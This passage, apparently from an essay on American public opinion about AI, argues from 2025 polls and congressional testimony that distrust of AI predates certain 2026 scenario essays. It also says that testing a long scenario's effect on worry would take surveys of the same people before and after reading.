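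Other polls suggest that many Americans were wary of AI before most of these documents appeared. In April 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues put OpenAI's approval rating at −24 and expected it to fall further as people lost jobs. That June, Beall told the House committee that polls showed the public was worried and wanted federal rules. Both statements predate the 2026 essays by at least seven months, so those essays cannot have created the distrust, though they may have added to it.

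Hoes and Gilardi's experiments tested only headlines. To find out whether a long scenario changes people's worries, and for how long, researchers would need to survey the same people before they read it and again some months later.
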